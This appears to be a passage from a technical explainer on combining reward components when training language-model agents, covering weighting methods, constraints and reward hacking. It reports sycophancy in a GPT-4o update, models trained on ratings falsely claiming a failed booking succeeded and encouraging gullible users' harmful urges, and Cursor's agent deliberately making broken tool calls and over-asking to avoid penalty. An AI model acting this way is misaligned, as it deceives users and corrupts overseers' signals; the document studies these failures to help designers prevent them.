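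OpenAI calls this an early assessment. It published no reward weights and no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so we can't tell how much of the flattery came from the ratings. The mechanism is plausible, however. If a developer adds an uncorrelated component with the same weighted spread as the existing reward, GRPO divides by a standard deviation about 1.4 times as large, which shrinks the original reward's contribution to about 71% of its former size. OpenAI doesn't say whether its training worked this way.

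OpenAI's tests before release missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on a release measured flattery. In A/B tests, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users.

Those A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that has learned to attract thumbs-up should do well on such a test whether or not its answers are better. The live tests at Meta have the same weakness, because they measured hearts after training on predicted hearts. A useful test of a rating-based reward needs at least one measure that users' approval doesn't affect.

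OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That would count against advice that pleases users at first but disappoints them later. But it would also make the signal rarer and harder to trace to a particular answer. In a later account, OpenAI added that it will test for flattery before releases and may block a release on its testers' judgement even when A/B results are good.

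### Models that learn to manipulate raters

Flattery is a mild form of a more general problem, which researchers had demonstrated before the GPT-4o update. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, using Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which learns from single answers marked good or bad.

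In one scenario, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users asked a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as drug use. Only 2% of users would reward encouragement, and the background information about those users suggested that they were gullible. The model learned to encourage them and to behave properly with nearly everyone else. Average ratings and spot checks would easily miss this.

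The remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples helped little in the therapy scenario, even when they made up to 75% of the training data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the false claims in the booking scenario, but the trained model learned to talk users out of booking instead. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed little change.

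These experiments used small models and simulated users designed to be exploitable, so they show what models can learn from such a reward, but not how often this happens in products. They also had no independent check of the result. A composite reward could add one in the booking scenario, though not in the therapy scenario, by counting a thumbs-up only if the ticket exists in the airline's database. False claims of success would then receive no reward.

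Later work supports the concern but doesn't settle how large the effect is. Nie and colleagues found, with real users, that their thumbs predictor rewarded the kind of flattery OpenAI had described. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) examines models tuned for warmth without user ratings. This tuning raised the rate of wrong answers by about 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the user stated a false belief. If ratings push a model towards warmth, as they did at Meta, it may lose some accuracy even if nobody rewards errors directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that most training against manipulation has had mixed success, and that rewarding true statements can teach subtler deception.

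### Using ratings to check the other components

A developer can avoid much of this by keeping ratings out of the reward. Han and colleagues tested their predictor of hearts as a check before release. Across ten versions of the chatbot that they hadn't trained on predicted hearts, the predictor's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in real hearts. They recommend using it alongside separate checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, since it mainly measures positive tone. The correlation might not hold for a version trained to raise the predictor's score.

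Ratings can also help a developer find errors in the judge. In the opening example, 1,000 runs produce 10 complaints. Those complaints have little effect as a reward, but a person can read all ten in an afternoon. If the judge gave several of those runs high marks, the reader may find a criterion missing from the rubric, such as whether the agent told the user about a failed step. The developer can add the criterion, and the judge will then apply it to every run, including those nobody rated.

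A thumbs-up that conflicts with the task check deserves the same attention. In Run C, the check could be faulty or the report could have misled the user, and someone has to read the run to find out. Complaints and conflicts can't show how common a fault is, because they come only from users who chose to respond. Estimating that also requires reading a random sample of unrated runs, which can supply the missing response rates too. If people grade 200 random runs and find 160 satisfactory, the developer can estimate that about 800 of the 1,000 users were satisfied, and that 8 thumbs-up mean a response rate of about 1% among them.

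## How are the weights chosen and adjusted?

Developers usually set reward weights by hand, and papers rarely explain the numbers. A fairly typical case comes from Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *PRIME*, a system that trains a model to carry out algorithms such as sorting and long division. Its reward is

R = 10 × task success + 1 × verification + 0.5 × efficiency + 0.1 × format

Efficiency is the share of allowed steps the run didn't use. The verification score starts at zero, and each rule the final state breaks lowers it by an amount that depends on the rule's severity. If every rule has a severity of 1, a final state that breaks twelve of them loses 12 points, which is more than a success earns, despite the 10-to-1 weights.

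*Beyond SFT-to-RL* (2026), on training models to answer questions about images, gives accuracy a weight of 0.8 and format a weight of 0.2. Other rewards have no explicit weights, so the range of each component acts as its weight. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, the maximum score is 3 for safety and 2 for format. The safety maximum is a by-product of the group size, because a judge compares each of four runs with the other three, and a run earns one point for a win and half a point for a tie. With eight runs per group, the safety maximum would rise to 7, which would more than double the weight of safety even if the developer only wanted more attempts per task.

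No one seems to have systematically counted how often developers test their weights. The ablations (experiments that remove or change one part of a system) that these papers emphasise mostly concern other choices. *PRIME* highlights the benefit of repeated verification, and *Learning When to Act or Refuse* compares two kinds of judge. In *Agentic Memory*, Yu, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to manage its own notes, with rewards for the task, for keeping its context short and for storing useful memories. They describe the weights as tunable. In their ablation, the full reward scored 0.544 on a question-answering test and the task reward alone scored 0.509. This is some evidence for including the extra components, but not for any particular weights. Fan and colleagues did more than most by trying several weights for their judge's score.

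### Keeping the smaller terms below one success

A developer who wants success to come first can choose weights that prevent the other components from outweighing it. To check the weights, the developer multiplies each smaller component's weight by its range, adds the results, and confirms that the total is less than the smallest possible gain in the task reward.

In the four-run example, quality can change the reward by 0.5, the step penalty by 0.3, and the user rating by 0.4, because the rating runs from −1 to +1. These add up to 1.2, but success is worth only 1, so a failed run can outscore a successful one. Weights of 0.4 for quality, 0.2 for steps and 0.15 for the rating reduce the total to 0.9. The worst possible success then scores 0.65 and the best possible failure 0.55. The advantage of Run C, the polished failure, falls from −0.05 to −0.30.

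This rule guarantees that every success outscores every failure, but a failure can still have a positive advantage. Suppose a group contains the slow success A, the polished failure C and two copies of the long failure D. With the new weights, they score 0.96, 0.51, −0.08 and −0.08, and the mean is 0.33. C scores above the mean, so training reinforces it. A gate would prevent this by giving all three failures a score of zero.

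If the task reward has several levels, the smaller terms have to fit between two neighbouring levels. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MEMCOMPOSER*, trained a model to choose which past experiences another agent should read before starting a task. The agent attempts the task several times with each selection, and the share of successes is the task reward. A penalty discourages large selections, but it stops at 0.1, while the smallest step in the task reward is 0.125, the value of one more success in eight attempts. No saving in memories can therefore compensate for a lost success. (A separate penalty applies to badly formatted selections.)

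However, the rule gives priority to measured success, which is noisy. If the true success rate is 50%, the share of successes in eight attempts has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, so a difference of one success is often luck. The rule still ranks that lucky success above a guaranteed saving in memory.

Xie and colleagues also discard any group in which every selection had the same success rate, so the penalties never determine an update on their own. The size penalty evidently didn't stop the model from choosing more experiences when more helped. On retail tasks, the average number selected rose from 2.52 before training to 3.73 afterwards.

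Normalising each component separately undoes the guarantee. With the safer weights, per-component normalisation gives run C an advantage of +0.07, although A stays ahead at +0.45. In larger groups, a failure can outscore a success. In a group of 64 where half the runs succeed, success is worth 2 after normalisation. If only one run has a thumbs-up, that click is worth 1.2. If half the runs also incur the full step penalty, avoiding it is worth 0.4, and a lead of two standard deviations in quality is worth 0.8. These total 2.4, so a failed run with all three would outscore a successful run with none. A developer who wants the guarantee has to check it on the values being summed, after any rescaling.

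### Comparing several settings

The dominance rule allows many settings, such as a quality weight of 0.4 or 0.1. A developer can choose among them with a sweep, training a separate agent with each setting and comparing the results.

Comparing weight settings requires measures that don't depend on the weights, such as the success rate on new tasks, quality grades from people or a different judge, and the number of steps in successful runs. The composite reward can't be used for this comparison because each setting defines it differently. In the four-run example, doubling the quality weight raised the group's mean score from 0.675 to 0.95 without changing the runs. It also helps to fix the selection rule in advance, such as choosing the setting with the best quality among those within one percentage point of the highest success rate.

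The result of a sweep may hold only for the training set-up that produced it. Lu and colleagues tested three fixed settings for mathematics twice, the second time apparently with a falling learning rate and almost no limit on the size of policy updates. The table shows accuracy and answer length for Qwen3-8B with GRPO, averaged over the best checkpoints.

| Weights for accuracy, conciseness and clarity | First set-up | Second set-up |
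|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 83.2%, 701 tokens | 83.6%, 831 tokens |
| Equal | 83.2%, 687 tokens | 83.0%, 861 tokens |
| 0.25, 0.375, 0.375 | 83.7%, 650 tokens | 83.5%, 842 tokens |

Moving weight from accuracy to the other two objectives shortened answers in the first set-up but lengthened them by about 1% in the second. Changing the set-up while keeping the same weights made answers 19% to 30% longer, a much larger effect than that of any weight change.

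Results also vary by chance. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, trained a small Qwen2.5 model three times with the same equal weights. Its final accuracy on mathematics averaged 35.9%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. A sweep with one run per setting could therefore easily select weights that did well by luck. But testing four values for each of three weights takes 64 training runs, or 192 if each combination is run three times. Most developers have the compute to vary only one or two weights, and the dominance rule helps narrow the range worth testing.

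### Fitting weights to people's choices

A developer can also estimate weights before training the agent at all. Reviewers read two complete runs of the same task and choose the one they would rather have received. A statistical model then finds the weights that best predict their choices:

ln(share choosing run 1 ÷ share choosing run 2) = aT × ΔT + aQ × ΔQ − aS × ΔS

Each Δ is the value for run 1 minus the value for run 2. This is the Bradley–Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models on pairs of answers, but here it has only three numbers to estimate. The fit can leave out the user rating, because the judgment of a reviewer who has read the whole run is better evidence than a user's click.

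Real pairs usually differ in several components, and logistic regression separates their effects. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose 100 reviewers judge each of three pairs, and each pair differs in only one component.

| Difference between the runs | Choose the better run | Log of the odds | Coefficient | Weight, with success at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 95% | 2.94 | 2.94 | 1 |
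| 0.5 points of quality | 70% | 0.85 | 1.69 | 0.58 |
| Full step penalty or none | 65% | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.21 |

The coefficient for quality is twice the log-odds because the runs differ by half a point in quality. Dividing every coefficient by 2.94 puts the weights on the scale of the four-run example. The fit gives quality slightly more weight than the developer's 0.5, and steps somewhat less than 0.3. Even with 100 choices per pair, the quality weight has a standard error of about 0.17, so 0.5 is well within the margin of error.

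Comparing the fitted weights' predictions with reviewers' actual choices can also show whether the components should be added together. The weights predict that 81% of reviewers would prefer the slow success A to the polished failure C. If 97% prefer A in practice, polish probably counts for less in a failed run than in a successful one, and a gate would describe people's preferences better. If all the reviewers choose success over failure, no finite weight on success fits best, which also suggests treating success as a condition.

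If the fit uses the judge's scores for quality, an unreliable judge gets a smaller weight because its scores predict the reviewers' choices less well. But this holds only for runs like those the reviewers saw, so the developer would need new comparisons once training has changed the agent's behaviour.

### Setting a budget instead of a weight

Sometimes a developer knows how much of something is acceptable but not what weight to give it in the reward. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, as described in *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*. Their agent handles complaints about food orders and can offer customers a voucher. The team wanted it to satisfy customers while issuing vouchers in fewer than 30% of conversations.

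A Lagrange multiplier turns such a limit into a weight. The training objective becomes

satisfaction − λ × (voucher rate − 0.30)

where λ is the price of a voucher, measured in satisfaction. The simplest procedure starts with λ at zero and adjusts it after each batch:

new λ = old λ + step size × (voucher rate − 0.30), but never below 0

The designer sets a limit on how many vouchers the agent should issue, and training adjusts the weight of the penalty for issuing them. The weight rises when the agent exceeds the limit, until it issues fewer, and falls, possibly to zero, when the agent stays under it.

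This simple rule can overshoot, because the agent takes time to respond to a new price. Gao and colleagues therefore use a PID controller, a method common in engineering. With e as the voucher rate minus 0.30, their update is

new λ = old λ + K_P × e + K_I × (sum of all e so far) + K_D × (change in e)

kept between 0 and 5. Suppose K_P is 0.2, K_I is 0.07 and K_D is zero. A voucher rate of 40% in the first batch raises λ from 0 to 0.027, and a rate of 38% in the second raises it to 0.056. If the rate then drops to 28%, λ still rises slightly, to 0.063, because the accumulated overspending outweighs the current saving. As printed, the formula keeps raising the price even when spending is exactly on budget, until later savings have cancelled the earlier excess.

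The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with simulated customers, who rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. The table shows results on the harder set of customers.

| Training | Voucher rate | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| No voucher penalty | 38.8% | 2.60 |
| Fixed penalty | 24.6% | 2.52 |
| PID controller | 30.8% | 2.74 |

A simpler update without the controller settled at 34.5%. The controller came closest to the limit but narrowly missed it. On an easier set of customers, the same model issued vouchers in 34.6% of conversations, while a 14-billion-parameter model stayed under 30% on both sets. A penalty weight that suits one mix of customers can evidently be too low for another.

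These results don't rule out a fixed penalty. The one in the table was too high for the target, and since training without a penalty gave 38.8%, a smaller penalty would probably have given about 30%. The controller's advantage is that it finds this value in one training run. The higher satisfaction must come from how training happened to proceed, or from chance, because removing a limit can't lower the best satisfaction an agent could achieve.

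A constraint also replaces only one weight. Gao and colleagues still set the weights for a judge's scores of the agent's conduct by hand, at 0.25 each. If an agent can't meet the limit, λ rises to its maximum, where the penalty may overwhelm the other terms.

The step limit applies to an average, so a developer has to choose carefully which runs to average. Like a fixed step penalty, a limit can encourage the agent to quit unless both the limit and the penalty derived from it apply only to successful runs.

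### Dynamic reward weighting

A constraint changes a weight to meet a limit the designer set. Other methods change the weights in response to training progress, because models learn some objectives much sooner than others. Lu and colleagues proposed two such methods, which they called dynamic reward weighting.

The first is for designers who already have weights. After each training step, the system tests the model on every objective and checks whether the result extends the Pareto front. It measures the extension by hypervolume, the size of the region that the front covers. With two objectives, this is an area. Suppose the only earlier checkpoint scored 0.8 on success and 0.5 on efficiency, and a new one scores 0.7 on both. The new checkpoint adds an area of 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The system then multiplies all rewards in the next batch by

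0.5 + 1.5 × tanh(added hypervolume)

which is about 0.71 here. The multiplier is 0.5 when there is no progress and approaches 2 when there is a lot.

Every component and every run gets the same multiplier, so the ratios between the designer's weights don't change. Under GRPO, the multiplier should have no effect, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels it. Lu and colleagues nevertheless report differences with GRPO. With the accuracy-focused weights, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% and answers shrank from 701 to 619 tokens. With the efficiency-focused weights, answers grew from 650 to 731 tokens. If their version of GRPO divides in the usual way, these differences are probably variation between training runs. The method could have a real effect with algorithms that skip the division, where it acts like a changing learning rate.

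The second method assumes no human preferences and changes the weights themselves. For each objective, it computes the gradient, the direction in which changing the model's parameters would improve that objective fastest. The objective's influence, I, is the dot product of its gradient with the sum of all the gradients. It is large when the objective still has a strong gradient of its own and when improving it would also improve the others. The update is

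new weight = old weight × e^(η × I ÷ μ)

where η is a learning rate and μ limits the size of the change. The system then rescales the weights to add up to 1. In the experiment on mathematics, all three weights started at one third. The weight for conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, and most of the difference went to accuracy.

With GRPO, this method reached 83.6% accuracy with 650-token answers, while the fixed settings in the same comparison used 831 to 861 tokens for similar accuracy. Ordinary tuning of the training set-up seems to have achieved about the same, since the efficiency-focused fixed weights had reached 83.7% with 650 tokens in the first set-up. The method improved accuracy more clearly with REINFORCE, an older algorithm, reaching 80.2% against 76.4% for the best fixed setting. It brought only limited gains for two other models, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy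 fell whenever their answers became shorter.

Computing a gradient for every objective also takes time. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) found that it lengthened each training step by 159% to 189%, even with only two rewards.

### SAW: weights based on relative spread

He and colleagues propose a cheaper method, Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting or SAW, which adds less than 3% to the training time. It assumes that a component has more to teach when its scores vary a lot relative to their average. For each batch, it computes every component's coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. A component's weight is its share of the total:

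weight of k = CV of k ÷ sum of all the CVs

If a component can be zero or negative, SAW first subtracts the component's lowest possible value. SAW can apply the weights to raw rewards, as in GRPO, or to rewards that GDPO has already normalised.

For a pass-or-fail reward with pass rate p, the coefficient of variation is √((1 − p) ÷ p). It is 3 when 10% of runs pass, 1 when half pass, and 0.33 when 90% pass. SAW therefore gives a component less weight as the model gets better at it.

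SAW's gains are small. With GRPO, it raised overall accuracy on the function-calling test BFCL from 32.55% to 33.53% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 36.27% to 36.35% for a 3-billion-parameter model. With GDPO, the gains were 0.2 and 1.0 points. On summaries of Reddit posts, SAW with GRPO raised the combined score for quality and conciseness from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20. The same language model and rubric graded the summaries in training and in the final test, so part of that gain could come from exploiting the judge.

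Low variation in a reward doesn't always mean that a model has learned the skill it measures. In the function-calling experiment, the correctness reward levelled off, at least temporarily, after 25 to 30 steps, and SAW then shifted weight from correctness to format. But the trained models still failed about two thirds of the test.

SAW would also be risky with sparse user ratings, because the choice of scale alone could decide whether they dominate the reward or hardly count. Suppose 0.1% of runs receive a heart, scored as 1, and all others score 0. These scores have a coefficient of variation of about 32. If half the runs succeed, success has a coefficient of 1, so the hearts would receive 97% of the weight. If the developer instead scores feedback from −1 to +1 and silence as 0, SAW adds 1 to every rating, and the same hearts have a coefficient of only 0.03. He et al. acknowledge that shifting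 a component's scale affects the result, and they tested the method with only two rewards at a time.

### COVER: protecting a component that is losing ground

Lu and Jiang studied what happens when one objective gets worse while others improve. A small Qwen2.5 model ended at 53.5% accuracy on mathematics when they rewarded only accuracy, but at 35.9% when they gave accuracy, conciseness and clarity equal weights. The two versions were close early in training, but the equally weighted one then lost much of what it had gained.

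They explain this with a covariance rule. A small update raises a component's average if runs with high total scores also tend to score high on that component, and lowers it if they tend to score low. In the four-run example with the original weights, the covariance between the user rating and the total score is −0.006, so an update on this group would slightly lower the average user rating, even though the reward gives it a positive weight.

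Their method, COVER, tracks a moving average of each component's covariance with the runs' advantages (slightly adjusted for the algorithm's limits on updates). The designer sets a target for it. When the average is below the target, the weight grows:

new weight = old weight × e^(η × (target − average covariance))

The weight stops changing when the average reaches the target. It never decreases, though its share of the total can fall if other weights grow.

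The table shows results for the same small model with different accuracy targets. "Drop" is the highest accuracy during training minus the final accuracy.

| Target | Final accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed weights) | 35.8% | 14.9 points |
| 0.15 | 35.1% | 16.5 points |
| 0.20 | 38.9% | 12.8 points |
| 0.30 | 38.3% | 11.7 points |
| 0.40 | 43.5% | 10.1 points |

At the highest target, accuracy's share of the total weight rose from a third to 74%. The conciseness score fell from 0.959 to 0.859, and accuracy was still well below the 53.5% reached by training on accuracy alone.

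When the target was 0.20 or higher, the covariance never reached it, so the accuracy weight rose at every step. COVER was then working more like a schedule that steadily increases one weight than like a controller that holds the covariance at a target. A developer might get much of the benefit by planning such an increase in advance, or by giving accuracy more weight from the start.

On easier mathematics problems, where COVER wasn't needed, accuracy was only slightly lower than with fixed weights (83.0% compared with 84.8%). On programming problems, it reduced the drop in the pass rate from 14.1 to 9.0 points, though answers were again less concise. But it didn't stop summaries from shrinking from 44 tokens to about 4 and losing most of their content. The covariance was almost never negative in the summarisation task. The rule predicts only the effect of the next small update, so it can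 miss the combined effect of many updates.

COVER also cannot determine whether a neglected component should be protected. If the user rating had a target in the four-run example, COVER would raise the rating's weight and so increase the reward for run C's misleading report.

How much any of these methods helps seems to depend strongly on the model. Lu and Jiang compared nine existing ways of combining objectives, including the gradient-based method and a Lagrange multiplier. On two small Qwen2.5 models, accuracy fell from its peak with nearly all nine methods. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, it fell only with fixed weights. On one Qwen2.5 model, the Lagrange multiplier ended with slightly higher accuracy than COVER (44% against 42%), but its answers were three to four times as long.

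### Do adaptive weights keep the designer's priorities?

The methods ask for different kinds of judgement from the designer.

| Method | What the designer supplies | What changes during training |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance rule | The range of each component | Nothing |
| Sweep | Separate outcome measures | Nothing |
| Fitted weights | People's choices between runs | Nothing |
| Constraint | A limit and controller settings | The weight of the limited component |
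| Hypervolume | Weights and test tasks | The size of all rewards together |
| Gradient-based | Starting weights and a learning rate | All weights |
| SAW | Minimum scores and, optionally, priorities | All weights |
| COVER | Starting weights and covariance targets | Weights of components below target |

A constraint keeps the designer's stated priority because its limit stays fixed while its weight changes. In the gradient-based method, in SAW and in COVER, the ratio between two weights at any moment is the designer's original ratio multiplied by a factor that comes from training, so the original weights only partly determine the trade-off.

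SAW lets the designer multiply each automatic weight by a priority. This doesn't preserve the trade-offs, although He and colleagues present it as a way to control the objectives' relative importance. For example, suppose the priorities are the safer weights of 0.4 for quality, 0.2 for steps and 0.15 for ratings, and the four runs form a batch. Half the runs succeed, so success has a coefficient of variation of 1. The smaller terms together can then change the reward by only 0.47 times as much as success does, so they can't outweigh it.

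If the agent improves until 90% of its runs succeed, while the other components vary as much as before, the coefficient for success falls to 0.33 and every other weight triples relative to it. Together, the smaller terms can then change the reward by 1.41 times the value of a success. A polished failure can again outscore a slow success, even though the designer hasn't changed any priorities. This becomes possible once the success rate passes about 82%.

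Lowering the weight on task success might be reasonable if the designer wants a reliable agent to concentrate on quality and speed. But that weight still matters, because it keeps the agent from giving up successes it has learned to achieve. A component's score may hardly vary only because the reward keeps enforcing it.

Developers can limit the drift by bounding the weights. With the safer weights, the smaller terms total 0.9, so they can grow by only about 11% relative to success before the guarantee fails. Halving all three starting weights would let an adaptive method double them without breaking the guarantee.

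## Why do agents trained on a mixture do things the designer did not want?

Even with well-chosen weights, an agent can learn behavior the designer did not want, because training raises the measured reward, which only approximates the designer's goal. The agent can therefore raise the reward in ways that don't serve that goal. Researchers call this reward hacking. Two theoretical results describe how much reward hacking a designer can rule out in advance.

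### Which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged

*Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) examines which extra rewards a designer can add without changing the best policy. Designers often reward progress to speed up learning, but this can produce behaviour they did not want. In one case the paper cites, a simulated cyclist was rewarded for riding towards its goal but not penalised for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles.

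Their solution uses a potential, Φ, a function that gives each state a number, such as how close the task is to completion. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the added reward must be

F = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, the agent earns the increase in potential when it makes progress and loses the same amount when it undoes that progress. Riding in a circle then earns nothing.

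Over a whole run, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving the potential of the last state minus that of the first. In the theorem, the potential at the end of a run is zero, so every run from the same starting point receives the same total added reward, and the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that for any added reward without this form, there is some environment and main reward where adding it makes a worse policy optimal.

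Ordinary reward components are not potential-based. The four example runs start from the same point, so a potential-based term would add the same total to each. Instead, weighted quality adds 0.20, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.15 to runs A, B, C and D. The step penalty subtracts 0.30 from A and D only, and the rating adds 0.20 to C only. A designer could define a potential that falls with every step, but resetting it to zero at the end would cancel the whole penalty.

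A designer adds a quality term because success alone doesn't identify the best work, so the term has to be able to change the best policy. The theorem is more useful for rewards meant only to help the agent learn, such as credit for sub-goals. But if GRPO scores only whole runs, a potential-based term adds the same amount to every run in a group, and subtracting the group's mean reward removes it. Such a term can help only if the algorithm gives credit to individual steps.

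The guarantee also applies only to the best policy, which training may never reach. The bonus in Wang's household experiments came close to the required form because it rewarded changes in prediction accuracy. The agents collapsed anyway, after GRPO had magnified tiny differences between failed runs by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

### When a proxy reward can be hacked

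*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) compares a true reward with a proxy, which replaces it in training. The pair is hackable if switching from one available policy to another can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward. The main theorem is that if the agent can choose any policy, the pair is unhackable only when both rewards rank all policies the same way or one of them gives every policy the same value.

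The four runs show why this is so strict. Suppose the designer's true reward is the gated sum, which gives A 0.90, B 1.30 and D 0, while training uses the plain sum, which differs only in giving D −0.15. (Leave out run C for now.) An agent that always produces one of these three runs can't hack the reward, because both versions rank B first, A second and D last. But an agent can also mix them:

| Policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
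|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B in 70% of runs, D in 30% | 0.91 | 0.865 |

Switching from the mixture to always producing A raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. When an agent can adjust its probabilities freely, almost any disagreement between the two rewards means that some change in its behavior will have this effect.

The result assumes that both rewards assign fixed numbers to states and actions, and that a policy's value is its expected total reward. It also assumes that the available policies include every small adjustment to at least one policy. Skalse and colleagues show that if the agent has only a finite list of policies, a proxy can be unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward.

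The theorem doesn't establish whether training will lead to a reversal or how much harm one would do. In the table, the true reward falls by only 0.01. The loss can be much larger if run C is included again, because C earns 0.65 under the plain sum and nothing under the gate. Since nearly every practical reward is hackable in this sense, it is more useful to ask which hacks are both easy to find and very harmful.

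### Four mechanisms

The failures in composite rewards mostly come from four mechanisms, each with its own remedy.

| Mechanism | Example | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One component pays for the loss of another | A polished report makes up for a failed task | A gate, or a smaller weight |
| A run escapes scoring | A broken tool call removes the run from the training data | Score every run |
| An incentive never reverses | Asking a question is always safer than editing | Make excessive caution costly |
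| A component is satisfied in form only | The agent splits code into tiny functions to look simpler | A better measure, or a second check |

The first mechanism is specific to mixtures. Run C is an example, and Tam and colleagues suspected the same problem when SMITH's judge gave partial credit to broken tools. The other three can also affect a single signal, but adding components creates more places for them to occur.

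Jackson and colleagues mention the function-splitting example as a way to game a complexity metric. Cursor's agent can also give the appearance of planning by creating a to-do list and leaving the items unfinished, and Cursor penalises this directly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a more deliberate case, in which an OpenAI model in training added unrelated string-parsing code to its answer because a hidden grading file checked for it.

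Better weights help only with the first mechanism. If a run never receives a score, the weights of the reward components don't matter, as Cursor found in production.

### Cursor's agent makes broken tool calls

When Cursor trained its coding agent, Composer, on real users' sessions, the team originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided a negative reward.

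It may seem odd that training could encourage runs it never used. Jackson and colleagues don't explain the mechanism in detail, but a simple case shows how it could work. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores 0, and the baseline is 0.6, the average over all tasks. On a hard task, valid attempts succeed 20% of the time. Their average advantage is

0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × (−0.6) = −0.40

Training therefore makes valid attempts at this task less likely overall. The lost probability goes to other actions, including broken calls, which training never discourages. On an easy task with 90% success, valid attempts have an average advantage of +0.30, so broken calls become rarer. The agent therefore learns to make broken calls mainly on tasks it is likely to fail, as Composer did.

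Comparing several attempts at the same task would largely remove this pull, because the advantages of the valid attempts would add up to zero. But real users normally see only one attempt per request.

Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. In the hard task above, a broken call that scores 0 has an advantage of −0.60, worse than the −0.40 average for a valid attempt, so trying the task becomes the better choice again.

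Other filters can create the same loophole. Some developers exclude runs that exceed the maximum length because they consider truncated runs hard to judge fairly. Cursor reports that other researchers had mixed results with this, and that one group saw outputs grow too quickly. Cursor found no benefit in small experiments and keeps the overlong runs in its training data. *Qwen-AgentWorld* closes a similar loophole by giving a zero when its judge malfunctions, so the model gains nothing by confusing the judge.

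### Cursor's agent asks instead of editing

In the second case, part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions.

Some of this was desirable, because Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous and to avoid editing too eagerly. But the incentive to edit less never reversed, because of what Jackson and colleagues call a quirk in the reward function. Without a correction, the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate. They don't say what the quirk was or how they changed the formula.

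A reward that deducts a point for each bad edit and gives nothing for a good one would favor asking a question over editing, however clear the request was. An edit with a 95% chance of being right would score −0.05 on average, while a question would score 0. The inaction trap that Li and Shi describe has the same cause. If good edits earned 1 point, the same edit would score 0.90 on average, and asking would score higher only when an edit was more likely to be wrong than right.

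A fixed penalty for every question would stop the decline but would also discourage useful questions. It seems better to score the whole conversation, so that a question earns credit if it leads to a better edit and none if the work never gets done. Scoring this way takes longer, and users who abandon a conversation may leave no clear signal.

Meta's predictor of thumbs ratings had the opposite bias. It scored long answers higher than questions to the user, because users mostly rated the final answer. Whether an agent asks too much or too little can depend simply on which turn receives the reward.

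### Do real users expose hacks?

Jackson and colleagues argue that training on live use increases the risk of reward hacking but also makes it harder to get away with. The model can exploit any part of the system that collects data, converts it into signals or computes rewards. In a simulation, a model that cheats just gets a higher score, but real users are trying to get work done and notice when it doesn't happen. Each attempted hack therefore works like a bug report, and if the reward captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition.

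The last step assumes what a designer most needs to show. Both of the Cursor agent's hacks occurred because the reward didn't capture what users wanted, and the reward didn't correct itself. The team found the second hack by monitoring the agent's editing rate, though user complaints may well have pointed to the same problem.

Users also notice some faults more easily than others. A developer will soon notice an agent that keeps asking questions and never edits, but may be pleased with an edit that works but introduces a security hole, or with a confident report of a test that never ran. Trial users liked the flattering GPT-4o update, and the simulated users in Williams and colleagues' booking experiment rewarded false claims of success. Live feedback is therefore more useful against hacks that interrupt the user's work than against those that hide a problem.

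Finding hacks this way also means that real users encounter the bad behaviour first. Cursor's pre-release tests and frequent updates limit the harm, but they would help less with damage that appears weeks later.

### Is a mixture harder to hack than a single signal?

Mixtures can help because a trick that fools one component may fail on another. Inserted praise could sway *Qwen-AgentWorld*'s judge but not its program checks. Tao and colleagues got their best results when a program's check limited a reward model's scores.

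The argument against combining rewards is that each component adds something to exploit. Suppose each of four components independently has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw. The chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. If the reward is a plain sum, one flaw may be enough for the agent to earn false reward without lowering its other scores. If a run had to satisfy all four components to earn anything, a worthless run would have to exploit a flaw in each, and the chance that all four are flawed is 0.01%.

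That second figure is far too optimistic for real systems because the components' errors aren't independent. For example, a judge and a user can both like the same misleading report. Requiring every component to pass also rejects more good work. If each of the four components independently rejects 10% of good runs, 34% of good runs earn no reward.

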